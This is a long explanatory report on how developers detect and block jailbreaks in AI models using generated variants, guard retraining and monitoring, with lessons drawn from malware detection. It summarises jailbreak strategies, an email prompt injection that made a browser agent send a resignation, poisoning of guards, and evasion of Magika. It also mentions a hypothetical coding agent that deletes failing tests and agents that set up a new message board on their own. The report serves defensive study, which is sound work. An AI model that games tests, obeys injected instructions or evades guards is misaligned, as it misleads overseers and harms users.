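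The variants help only if they differ from the caught attack in the ways that the next real attack will. A thousand new captions would train the detector to ignore captions, but wouldn't help it catch a prankster who prints more slowly. In published tests, proliferation has worked extremely well against close relatives of a caught attack and fairly well against alterations that researchers chose in advance. There is much less evidence about how well it works against attackers who are trying to get around the resulting defence.

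### The malware precedent

Antivirus companies have this problem at the start of every outbreak. Thousands of variants may follow a new piece of malware, but in the first hours analysts have few samples to learn from. In *One-Shot Malware Outbreak Detection Using Spatio-Temporal Isomorphic Dynamic Features* (2019), Park, Gondal and colleagues tested whether one sample could be enough. They were from the security company Trend Micro and Federation University Australia.

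They ran each program in a sandbox and recorded, in order, its API calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). A neural network then learned to compress each record into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the record from it. During training, a second network pushed the numbers towards a smooth, bell-shaped spread, which helped separate records that were really different. To check a new program, the detector compares the program's list with those of known malware and raises an alarm if the difference from any of them is below a threshold.

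This method resembles proliferation because the network learns which records would count as near neighbours of a sample, but it doesn't write any new malware. The team's companion study, *Generative Malware Outbreak Detection*, applies a similar network to program instructions. Trend Micro's *Using Machine Learning to Detect Malware Outbreaks With Limited Samples* describes that network as approximating what lies close to the few samples available.

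Park and colleagues had 2,855 samples of Mac malware. Human experts sorted them into 353 patterns of behaviour, and the network trained on one sample of each. It then matched 99.1% of the malware to the right pattern and flagged 0.1% of harmless programs, or about four of the 3,771 in the test. The best ordinary classifier the team tried caught only 46%. In one case the network matched two samples even though one had reached the internet and then done things the other never did.

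These results are less impressive than they look. The 353 training samples were also in the test set, although the detector would still have scored about 99% without them. A bigger problem is that the experts had grouped the malware by its API calls, the same information the detector used, so every test sample had a close relative in the training set. The study provides good evidence that one sample is enough to recognise its close relatives, but little evidence about malware that behaves differently.

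The results are also sensitive to the threshold. Loosening it by a factor of four caught every malware sample but raised false positives from 0.1% to 5.7%, while tightening it by a factor of two and a half cut detection to 86%. Park and colleagues could compare these settings on labelled test files, but an analyst in the first hours of an outbreak would have to guess.

### How Rapid Response works

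*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced proliferation as a defence for language models. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best jailbreak defences within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and block each new kind soon after it appears.

Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six jailbreak strategies that other researchers had published:

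- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request until it works
- ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task
- Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying
- Crescendo, which approaches the subject gradually over several messages
- Cipher, which puts the request into code

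Peng and colleagues also made an altered version of each strategy, for example by switching to another code or adding more examples. A defence could be trained on the original strategies but not on the altered ones.

The benchmark uses three target models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each has a guard, a separate model that reads every request first and blocks the ones it classes as harmful. The guard in these tests was Meta's Llama Guard 2.

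For each strategy, the defender starts with one or a few successful jailbreaks. Another language model summarises how an example works, then writes a new attack that uses the same strategy for a different harmful purpose. Peng and colleagues asked for 1,000 variants per strategy. Some were faulty, including one that was just a harmless request for instructions on making an emergency alarm from household items. A guard trained on such mistakes may learn to block harmless requests.

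The team compared five defences, all of which used the variants.

| Defence | How it uses the variants | Performance on altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the guard further on the variants and on harmless requests | Best of the five |
| Pattern rules | A language model writes a text pattern for each variant, and a match blocks the request | Much worse than on the original strategies |
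| Embedding classifier | Converts each request into numbers that reflect its meaning, and learns to separate attacks from harmless requests | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Guard with examples | Shows the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new request | Held up better than the patterns and the embedding classifier |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the request, which a language model wrote to neutralise a similar attack | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

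With one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their aim) more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. Both figures are averages over the three target models.

The variants were responsible for much of this. Peng and colleagues also trained the guard on a single example of each strategy, repeated until the training set was just as large. The average attack success rate over both tests was then 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full 1,000 variants. A guard trained on one repeated example can't learn which features are essential to the attack. When the variants change the purpose but keep the strategy, the guard learns to recognise the strategy.

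The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that generated them. For one defence, replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, although some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. The other four defences gained very little from a stronger model. A defender with a weaker model can therefore get most of the benefit by generating many variants.

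### Why pattern rules did worse on the second test

With one example per strategy, pattern rules cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold on the first test. When the team altered the attacks, the rules' performance fell much further than the fine-tuned guard's.

The likely reason is that each variant kept the structure of the original jailbreak and replaced the harmful purpose, so all 1,000 shared a good deal of text or formatting. A pattern that matched the shared part would catch new attacks with the same structure, whatever their purpose. The altered versions changed that structure, so the pattern could miss them. For example, a pattern that matches long strings of numbers will catch a request written in a numerical code but not one written in Morse code, even though both attacks use the same idea.

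Like the technician's caption rule, a pattern also can't generalise to new forms of an attack. The fine-tuned guard had learned a lot about language before it saw the variants, so it could sometimes recognise a familiar strategy in an unfamiliar form. Variants alone couldn't make up for this difference. Going from no variants to 1,000 per strategy only halved the attack success rate against pattern rules, but cut it to about a ninth against the fine-tuned guard.

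Pattern rules could still protect the system while the guard is training, like the narrow signatures that Brumley and colleagues suggest deploying first.

### The cost in harmless requests

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues call the increase acceptable. It was smallest for guard fine-tuning, partly because they reset the guard's threshold after training to keep the refusal rate on its training data at the old level.

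Peng and colleagues' test was easy, though. They took the harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and removed inappropriate material, which probably took out many of the borderline requests that a guard is most likely to block by mistake. The guard had also trained on other WildChat requests, which they acknowledge probably helped its score.

Even a small increase in refusals matters to a company with millions of users. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier system of this type refused an extra 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation, which together limited its practical use.

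### What the benchmark leaves out

Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, before anyone had seen the defences. The 15-fold figure therefore applies to six particular changes. Milder or harsher changes might have produced a very different figure.

The attackers in the benchmark also never adapt to the defence, whereas *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that real attackers typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Peng and colleagues say attackers who learn how the response works might design attacks to exploit it, but they did not test this. The jailbreaks in circulation change anyway, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) illustrates with votes on a site where people shared them.

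An attacker without a new idea can still try again. If each attempt had a 1.3% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 53 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. A developer can make this harder by banning accounts that keep triggering the guard.

The benchmark also assumes that somebody will notice a successful jailbreak by examining the model's output afterwards. Noticing the attack is often the hardest part, as with the January incident that Anthropic overlooked until August, and a rapid response can't begin until someone does.

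### What developers report

Anthropic tested proliferation on attacks by real people. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version and split the prompts into two halves by date. It generated variants from the first half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If the halves were equal in size, about 42 prompts succeeded instead of 880.

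This is better evidence than the benchmark because people devised the later attacks, and Anthropic did not choose how they would differ from the earlier ones. But Anthropic had thousands of prompts to work from, rather than a single example. The attackers in the second half had also finished before the new classifier existed, so they couldn't react to it.

The new classifier also flagged 21.5% of a set of very difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%. These are harmless exam-style questions, so biologists might well notice the difference. Anthropic expected that generating harmless biology questions for the training data would reduce the problem.

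Training the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and testing it took another hour or two. Putting it into production could take days. Anthropic also runs slower monitors over past conversations, pays people who report jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. Any of these may supply the first example sooner.

Whether a response within days is fast enough depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues think the approach suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers. Anthropic explicitly assumes the second case. It expects that a person without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon, and that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available at most one day in every five to ten. Interrupted access would then be a serious obstacle. If one good answer were enough,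 the attacker could get it on the first day, and patching the jailbreak on the second would be too late. Anthropic admits it is uncertain about this.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's safeguards among the production systems that use Rapid Response. It shows that attackers can mistrain the guard by planting examples for Rapid Response to learn from. Defenders therefore need to check a caught example before they generate variants of it.

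A more recent case began with a single report in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one instance, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The document does not say whether Anthropic generated variants of the technique to train the classifier.

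The 99% applies to the technique in the report, so it corresponds to Peng and colleagues' easier test. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions. It says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but not how much more often. All the other models Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, so blocking this one technique probably did little for security by itself. The new classifier may be more valuable if it also stops related techniques that are more dangerous.

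Making a classifier less strict can take longer than making it stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier. The company consulted experts about which harmless uses to allow, generated new training data from the revised rules, and checked that the retrained classifier still caught harmful requests.

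### Attacks that the defender finds first

Some developers generate their own attacks instead of waiting to catch one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The model tries an injection in a simulator, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and uses it to improve the attack before trying again. In one test, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

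OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed. It says it can also start from techniques seen in real attacks and have its system imitate them, which is close to proliferation. The company has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. But it published no attack success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became.

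*DARWIN* (2026) similarly trains a guard continuously against a simulated attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe requests across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. That figure is recall, so it doesn't account for false positives.

A simulated attacker can explore a wider range of attacks than variants of one example cover, but it may never try what a real attacker does. A caught case is a real attempt, so it makes sense to use both.

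### Learning from real attacks as they arrive

A guard can also adapt without generated variants. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) began by showing that a fixed guard can do badly on unfamiliar attacks. Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe requests, but 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests under three different disguises.

Their own guard flags requests that are unlike anything in its training data as possible new jailbreaks, and trains on them in small steps. It reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two steps, though one attack took 38. This method doesn't require generating variants, but the guard has to detect that an attack is unusual.

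Other defenders use examples without training on them. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) proposes storing examples of safe responses to known attacks. When a request arrives, the system retrieves the most similar examples and shows them to the model. A defender can add a new example immediately, but the system has to retrieve the right one each time. Peng and colleagues' guard with examples, which worked in much the same way, did worse than the fine-tuned guard.

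### Variants of harmless requests

If every training example with a certain form is an attack, a guard may learn to treat the form itself as dangerous. A guard trained on role-play only in jailbreaks may block someone who wants to rehearse a job interview. The harmless requests in Peng and colleagues' training set were ordinary, so they did little to prevent this mistake.

The Chinese security company Sangfor also generates harmless variants. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been the main way of updating Sangfor's commercial guard since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples of it. For a new jailbreak technique, language models work out how it changes the wording of a request, then apply the same changes to harmful and harmless requests from a stock that covers ten types of harm. For a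 new harmful subject, such as help with gambling, the models write harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subject, such as requests for advice on how to stop.

Each round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. The system checks the labels, which should catch mistakes like the emergency alarm. It then keeps every example that the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and a smaller share of the easy ones. Without the easy ones, the guard's F1 score fell by 0.08 or 0.09 in the two rounds that the team examined.

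The benefit is clearest for role-play requests. Before its update, Sangfor's guard caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Afterwards it caught about 98% of the harmful ones and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones. A developer that measured only attack success would have seen almost no improvement, and might never have noticed that the guard was blocking harmless requests.

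An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues tested six of them on real customer traffic. Three of the six were jailbreak techniques, which they also tested on attacks recreated from other researchers' work. The final guard had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97 on the recreated attacks, so what it had learned also applied beyond Sangfor's own customer traffic.

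They also compared Sangfor's system with AdaptiveGuard. AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two kinds of misinformation, because the requests looked too much like ordinary text to be marked as unusual. Sangfor's system learned both, but only after people had confirmed that they were harmful. Ming and colleagues keep that human step partly because it makes the system harder to poison.

Sangfor's results don't show that one example would have been enough, since every round started with at least 30. The guard also handles only single exchanges, so it doesn't address attacks like Crescendo, which build up over several messages. Ming and colleagues don't report whether attackers changed their methods after an update.

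The system failed to handle only one threat, an attack in a language with little written material for models to learn from. The models that generated the training data were weak in that language and produced poor examples. After two failed rounds, Sangfor's staff took over. Defenders will probably have the same trouble with any attack that their models can't imitate well, and will have to collect or write the examples themselves.

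## How do attackers adapt once a detection is known?

Most tests of proliferation have used attackers who could not react to the finished defence, but real attackers can. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) recounts how adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, including 13 broken in a single 2020 study. An attacker who learns how a detector works can disguise the next attack or feed the detector misleading training samples. Publicity also attracts attackers who were not involved in the first case. Some adaptation requires no knowledge of the detection. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents started a second message board after a server rebuild erased the first.

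### How viruses changed their form

Early viruses copied themselves exactly, so a scanner could recognise every copy by one string of bytes. Virus authors responded in steps, which the goose program can illustrate. Suppose the technician blocks any file that contains the caption "Honk if you hate Mondays". The prankster can scramble the caption and add a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. The file no longer contains the readable caption, but it does contain the routine, so the technician writes a rule for that.

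A polymorphic virus gets around that second rule by giving each copy a different unscrambling routine. One early example was 1260, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990 by adding encryption to an older virus and varying the decryption code. Two copies of such a virus may share very few bytes even though they do exactly the same thing.

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) reports that traditional scanners could not detect the most sophisticated polymorphic viruses at a reasonable cost. Antivirus companies responded with generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, waits for the program to decrypt itself, and then looks for the familiar pattern in the decrypted code. This worked because a polymorphic virus has to decrypt its real code before running it, and that code stayed the same from copy to copy. Scanners with a built-in simulator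 became so much stronger that a later paper, *Hunting for Metamorphic*, describes most polymorphic viruses as boring.

Some virus authors then wrote metamorphic viruses, which rewrite all of their code for each copy. A program that needs the number 30 might add 10 and 20 in one copy and subtract 15 from 45 in the next. Decrypting these viruses doesn't help much, because there is no fixed code underneath. But each copy still has to carry out the virus's actions, and a behavioural rule can look for those.

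Defenders of language models can borrow the idea behind generic decryption, which is to check for an attack at the point where its disguise has to come off. An encoded jailbreak is hard to recognise when it arrives, but if it works, the model produces a harmful answer or takes a harmful action. Checking the answer or action takes more computation and happens later than checking the prompt, just as generic decryption did compared with reading a file.

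### Learning from samples that the attacker wrote

In the early 2000s, researchers built systems that wrote signatures automatically by finding patterns that appeared in malicious network traffic but not in normal traffic. The first systems did very well, but Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) point out that these systems had faced attackers who were not adapting. Each worm sent almost the same text every time, because no such system was in wide use and worm authors had no reason to vary it.

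*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves that an attacker who adapts can force any system of this type to make a minimum number of mistakes. In the paper's model, the correct signature consists of *n* patterns that must all be present. The attacker surrounds each pattern with decoys, so the learner has *r* equally plausible candidates for each one. That leaves *rⁿ* possible signatures, or about 1.1 trillion for 10 patterns with 16 candidates each.

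The learner receives one item at a time, guesses whether it is malicious, and then finds out the right answer. The attacker can choose items on which the remaining possible signatures disagree, so that either guess may be wrong and each mistake rules out only about half of them. Narrowing 1.1 trillion signatures to one takes 40 halvings, so the attacker can force 40 mistakes. Guessing at random helps a little, but the learner must still expect at least 20 mistakes.

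The attacker can do much more damage if the learner is allowed only one kind of error.

| Restriction on the learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | With 10 patterns and 16 candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| None | *n* log₂ *r* | 40 |
| No false positives | *n*(*r* − 1) | 150 missed attacks |
| No missed attacks | *rⁿ* − 1 | About 1.1 trillion false positives |

A learner that must never raise a false alarm has to keep every candidate in its rule until it sees an attack that lacks that candidate. The attacker can drop the 150 decoys one at a time, so each attack lets the learner remove only one. A learner that must never miss an attack is far worse off because it can learn only from harmless items, which carry much less information about what an attack needs.

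Venkataraman and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the learner works, though not its exact settings, and can make convincing decoys. They also assume, in the defender's favour, that every label is correct and that the true signature never changes. The learner can eventually find the signature because it stays fixed, so an attacker who could keep switching to new exploits might force mistakes indefinitely.

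The limits are weaker when the patterns in an attack seldom appear together in normal traffic. In the same example, if only half of them do, the minimum number of mistakes for one common class of learners falls from 40 to four. A real system might make more, but automatic signatures have a better chance against attacks of this kind.

Defenders should therefore prefer combinations of features that are rare among ordinary users, such as the Chinese espionage group's cover story and very high request rate. They can also use vulnerability signatures, because adding decoys to an attack does not change the condition that triggers the flaw.

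### Samples planted to mislead

Defenders may have caught a sample because the attacker wanted them to. For example, the prankster could add a block of text from the company's invoices to the goose program and leave a copy where the technician will find it. If the technician bases his rule on that text, the rule will block the invoices, which will cause more trouble than the geese did. An attacker can also try to make a detector ignore one particular attack.

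Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tested the second possibility in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*. They assumed that security companies retrain their classifiers on files from public sources, and that an attacker can add many altered harmless files to those sources. As the share of planted files grew, the classifier's detection rate for the attacker's chosen malware fell from 99.23% to 0%. On average, it reached zero when planted files made up about 7.5% of the training set. The classifier still caught other malware, including relatives of the chosen program, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

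Few attackers could do this at full scale. Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success against a real company would take a few million uploaded files, or a hidden change to a code library that many programs use. The planted files were harmless training examples, not captured attacks, so the study is only indirect evidence about a misleading sample.

A defender who starts from one caught case could be easier to mislead, because they have no other evidence. If an attacker planted that case, proliferation can make the problem worse by generating more examples like it, as in *Rapid Poison*.

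Defenders may benefit from using two different kinds of detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot paired a malware classifier with a second detector that picks out the most unusual files for a person to inspect, so the attacker had to get past both. Planting more files sometimes lowered the attacker's success rate, because the second detector began to flag files with the attacker's hidden mark as unusual. The attacker knew only a tenth of the original training data, and one who knew more might have planted files more carefully.

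Defenders also have reason to check where a sample came from before building anything on it. An outsider can upload a file to a public collection fairly easily, but would have more trouble planting a record in a developer's own logs. Even those logs can't be fully trusted if the suspect is a model that can alter them.

### How quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date

A detector can also decay when no attacker is targeting it specifically. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless WildChat requests, all dated between February and December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks used 76 templates from archived copies of a jailbreak-sharing site. The team drew ten a day, favouring templates that were popular or rising in the site's votes. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums, and the team checked them by hand because many of the existing labels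 were wrong.

The team trained one detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The detector declined slowly for a field in which people post new attacks almost every day, but by the end it was missing more than 25 times the share it missed at the start.

The team retrained a second detector every week on its own labels. The detector labelled the week's requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and these were added to its training data as if the labels were correct. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the detector that never changed. Retraining on perfect human labels gave the same result, so the team could avoid the expense of weekly human labelling without missing more jailbreaks.

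This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Each week's detector could still label most of the next week's attacks correctly, including those that had changed slightly. The method also needed enough human labels at the start. With human labels for only the first week instead of the first month, the detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, and the monthly result was hardly better than with no retraining. A defender with one caught case has much less than a week of labelled attacks, so self-training is more useful for maintaining a detector than for building the first one.

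The figures probably overstate how well the method works, too. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, so the detector often received a familiar template with a new harmful request attached. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not design jailbreaks to avoid it. The rise to 5.5% therefore measures ordinary change in the jailbreaks people were using, and a determined attacker could have evaded the fixed detector much sooner. An attacker who knew that the detector relied on its own labels would also have a reason to try to corrupt them.

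Self-training has a more basic weakness with wholly new attacks. If the detector misclassifies a new kind of jailbreak as a harmless request, it will add that mistake to its training data and may become more confident in it. The team therefore built a separate method, which it calls active monitoring, that tests what a suspected jailbreak does, regardless of how it looks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it. It then tries the same jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm. If the model complies across at least five types, the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak.

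On the main data, active monitoring did worse than the retrained detector. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. But it did far better on two kinds of machine-generated attack missing from the data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

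A 1% false positive rate would be too high for blocking requests on a large service. The team suggests using active monitoring to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who can then add confirmed examples to the other detector's training data. Monitoring could also supply the first example that Rapid Response needs. It can't do this for every attack, because it looks for jailbreaks that work with many requests and may miss one written for a single purpose.

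### A weakness in Gmail's file sorting

Gmail checks attachments in stages because running its most thorough scanners on every file would take too much computing power. One stage uses Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right scanner, such as the one for PDFs. Google had also published Magika for anyone to download.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) at Google and Google DeepMind tested whether attackers could make Magika misidentify a file, which would send malware to the wrong scanner. They report that changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. They also got one malicious file through Gmail to a second account of their own, but Gmail's other checks meant that this worked only under certain conditions. The 90% success rate therefore applies to Magika, not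 Gmail as a whole.

The team then developed a defence, and Google deployed it in Gmail. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

These two rates describe attackers with different knowledge. Before the change, the public version of Magika was identical to the one in Gmail, so an attacker could practise on an exact copy. The defended version depends on a secret key, so the attacker in the second test had to practise on 512 imitations. Secrecy alone would have produced some of the improvement. When the team simply retrained a private copy of Magika, an attacker with one imitation succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, compared with about 90% for an attacker with an exact copy. Training more imitations restored most of the attackers' lost success, but the final defence was much more effective against that approach.

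Nasr and colleagues also tried adding attack examples to the training data, as developers do in proliferation. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the examples had ten altered bytes, and to below 90% when they had 15. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time. Hoffman describes the same conflict in many security systems, where making a model harder to deceive often makes it worse at its ordinary job. At Gmail's volume, a drop of even two percentage points would affect a great many files.

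An attacker who obtained the key could still fool Magika despite the defence, and nothing prevents attackers from changing more than 50 bytes if the malware still runs. Nasr and colleagues wanted only to make Magika robust enough that it was no longer the weakest part of the system, which is a sensible goal when no known method removes the problem completely.

### What to publish, and when

Publishing a weakness informs attackers who would not otherwise have found it. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured what happens after publication, using data from 11 million computers running software from the security company Symantec. They started with malicious files that antivirus software had linked to known weaknesses, then searched download records going back to February 2008 for earlier copies.

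The study found 18 weaknesses that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, 11 of them not previously known to have been exploited that early. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one lasted 30 months. Most of the attacks were small. Those on eight of the weaknesses reached three or fewer of the computers in the data, although those on three others reached thousands or more.

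After a weakness was disclosed, the number of attacks exploiting it rose by a factor of between two and 100,000, depending on the weakness, and the number of different malicious files exploiting it rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras think many malware writers probably added the proven exploit to their own malware, and doubt that attackers were just repackaging the same files.

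The size of the increase is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks differently before and after disclosure. Before disclosure, they counted downloads of files that antivirus software later recognised. Afterwards, they counted antivirus detections. Their search also missed 24 weaknesses that Symantec's analysts had already reported, often because the malware was polymorphic and the early copies did not match the later ones. These differences could easily explain a twofold increase, but almost certainly not a 100,000-fold one. Some attacks might also have grown without disclosure, since an attack that is already spreading is more likely to be noticed.

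This does not prove that disclosure does more harm than good. Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing a weakness even before a fix exists, expect attacks to increase but count on the pressure to make companies fix weaknesses faster. Earlier studies disagree about whether faster fixes justify the extra attacks, and Bilge and Dumitras measured the attacks but not how quickly people installed fixes. Silence also did harm, because a few attackers had been using these weaknesses for most of a year against victims who had no defence. Once a weakness was public, up-to-date antivirus software could usually detect the attacks.

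Publishing an AI attack may bring less benefit, because developers can't yet permanently fix prompt injection, even under pressure. Other defenders still gain a lot, because they can search their own records for signs of the attack, as SolarWinds' customers did, and check whether their systems have the same weakness. Attackers gain a working example if the report includes one, and they can privately test their next attack against any published detection rule.

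Deciding what to publish is easier when defenders consider each part of a case separately. A description of what a model did and which safeguards failed helps other developers without giving attackers much they can use. The exact prompt is harder to judge. Roccia wants companies to publish prompts so that others can write detection rules for them, but anyone can copy a published jailbreak that still works. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence and withheld the code for their attack, though universities may ask for it.

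One compromise is to tell the affected parties first and publish after they have had time to respond. The Magika researchers got permission from the Gmail team before testing, sent malware only to themselves, and published once the defence was in place. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to JFrog, and AISI notified GitHub after its own incident in July 2026. Private notice can also reveal more cases, as Anthropic's notice to Irregular seems to have done.

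The delay before disclosure should be short, because attackers may hurry if they expect a weakness to become public. Bilge and Dumitras mention that attackers sent a malicious file from the 2011 attack on the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before disclosure. Deciding whom to tell can also be hard. Hoffman notes that an input that deceives one model will often deceive others trained for the same task, so a jailbreak found in one company's model may be a problem for most of its competitors.

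Organisations have set up channels for this kind of sharing. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. In 2024 it added a scheme in which organisations submit AI incidents and receive anonymised reports of incidents elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. This lets a developer warn its main competitors without warning attackers, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share. A smaller company that builds products on the members' models may still have to wait for a public report.

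## How can one tell whether a defence is overfitted to the caught case?

A defence is overfitted if it relies on an accidental feature of the caught case. Such a defence will miss any attack that lacks that feature, even if no attacker adapts to it.

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent deletes the failing tests with a file manager called Tidybird instead of repairing the program. The company catches this and has a language model write 1,000 variants of the transcript, with different programs and wording. It trains a detector on 800 of them, along with 800 harmless transcripts from its customer service agent. The detector makes no mistakes on the other 200 variants and another 200 harmless transcripts.

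But every variant mentions Tidybird and no customer service transcript does, so the detector could have got its perfect score just by looking for that name. A month later, another agent switches off failing tests with a different tool, and the detector misses it. The detector also raises a false alarm about an agent that used Tidybird to delete duplicate holiday photographs. The same shortcut caused both errors. If one language model wrote all the variants, a detector could also learn to look for that model's writing style.

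Another 10,000 variants of this kind would not have revealed the problem. The company needed test items that separated the name from the conduct, such as cases where tests were deleted but the name Tidybird did not appear, and cases where the name appeared but no tests were deleted.

### Misleading tests in malware research

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues found a similar shortcut in DREBIN, a well-known detector of Android malware. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, a mix researchers can easily end up with if they ignore where their samples come from. DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware in this experiment, but only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. In the first experiment, the address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted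 most towards an app being harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

Accuracy alone, the share of all apps that the detector classified correctly, would barely have shown the problem. It fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one.

Arp and colleagues also compared an elaborate neural-network detector with a crude rule that only counted network traffic. On a recording of one simulated attack, with false positives held at 0.1%, the neural network caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic and the crude rule caught 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous that a high score was poor evidence that a detector was good. A defender with one caught case can make the same comparison with little effort. The test is too easy if a rule that looks for "Tidybird" scores as well as the new detector.

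The team then checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors, and every paper had at least three. In 90% of them, the data at least partly misrepresented the real problem. In 73%, the detector benefited somewhat from information it would not have in practice, a mistake called data snooping. OpenAI ran a similar risk when it tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied. The 30 papers were not a random sample. The reviewers also gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the true figures for these papers may be higher.

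One common form of data snooping is training a detector on samples newer than those it is tested on. Researchers often test malware detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle their samples, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this until they have tested on every part. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) points out that this lets newer samples into the training data. New malware families keep appearing, and after shuffling, the training data will probably contain at least one member of each. In real use, the detector would face a new family without having trained on any of its members.

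To measure the effect, they collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malicious, roughly the share other studies suggest for apps in circulation. With cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91, and another published detector, MaMaDroid, had 0.83. When the team trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

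An unrealistic proportion of malware in the data can hide even a fall this large. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, both detectors scored above 0.9 even though they were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. But a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such data, compared with 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malicious.

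Bad tests can also lead a defender to choose the wrong detector. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three detectors in the study, but it did worst once the team corrected the dates and proportions.

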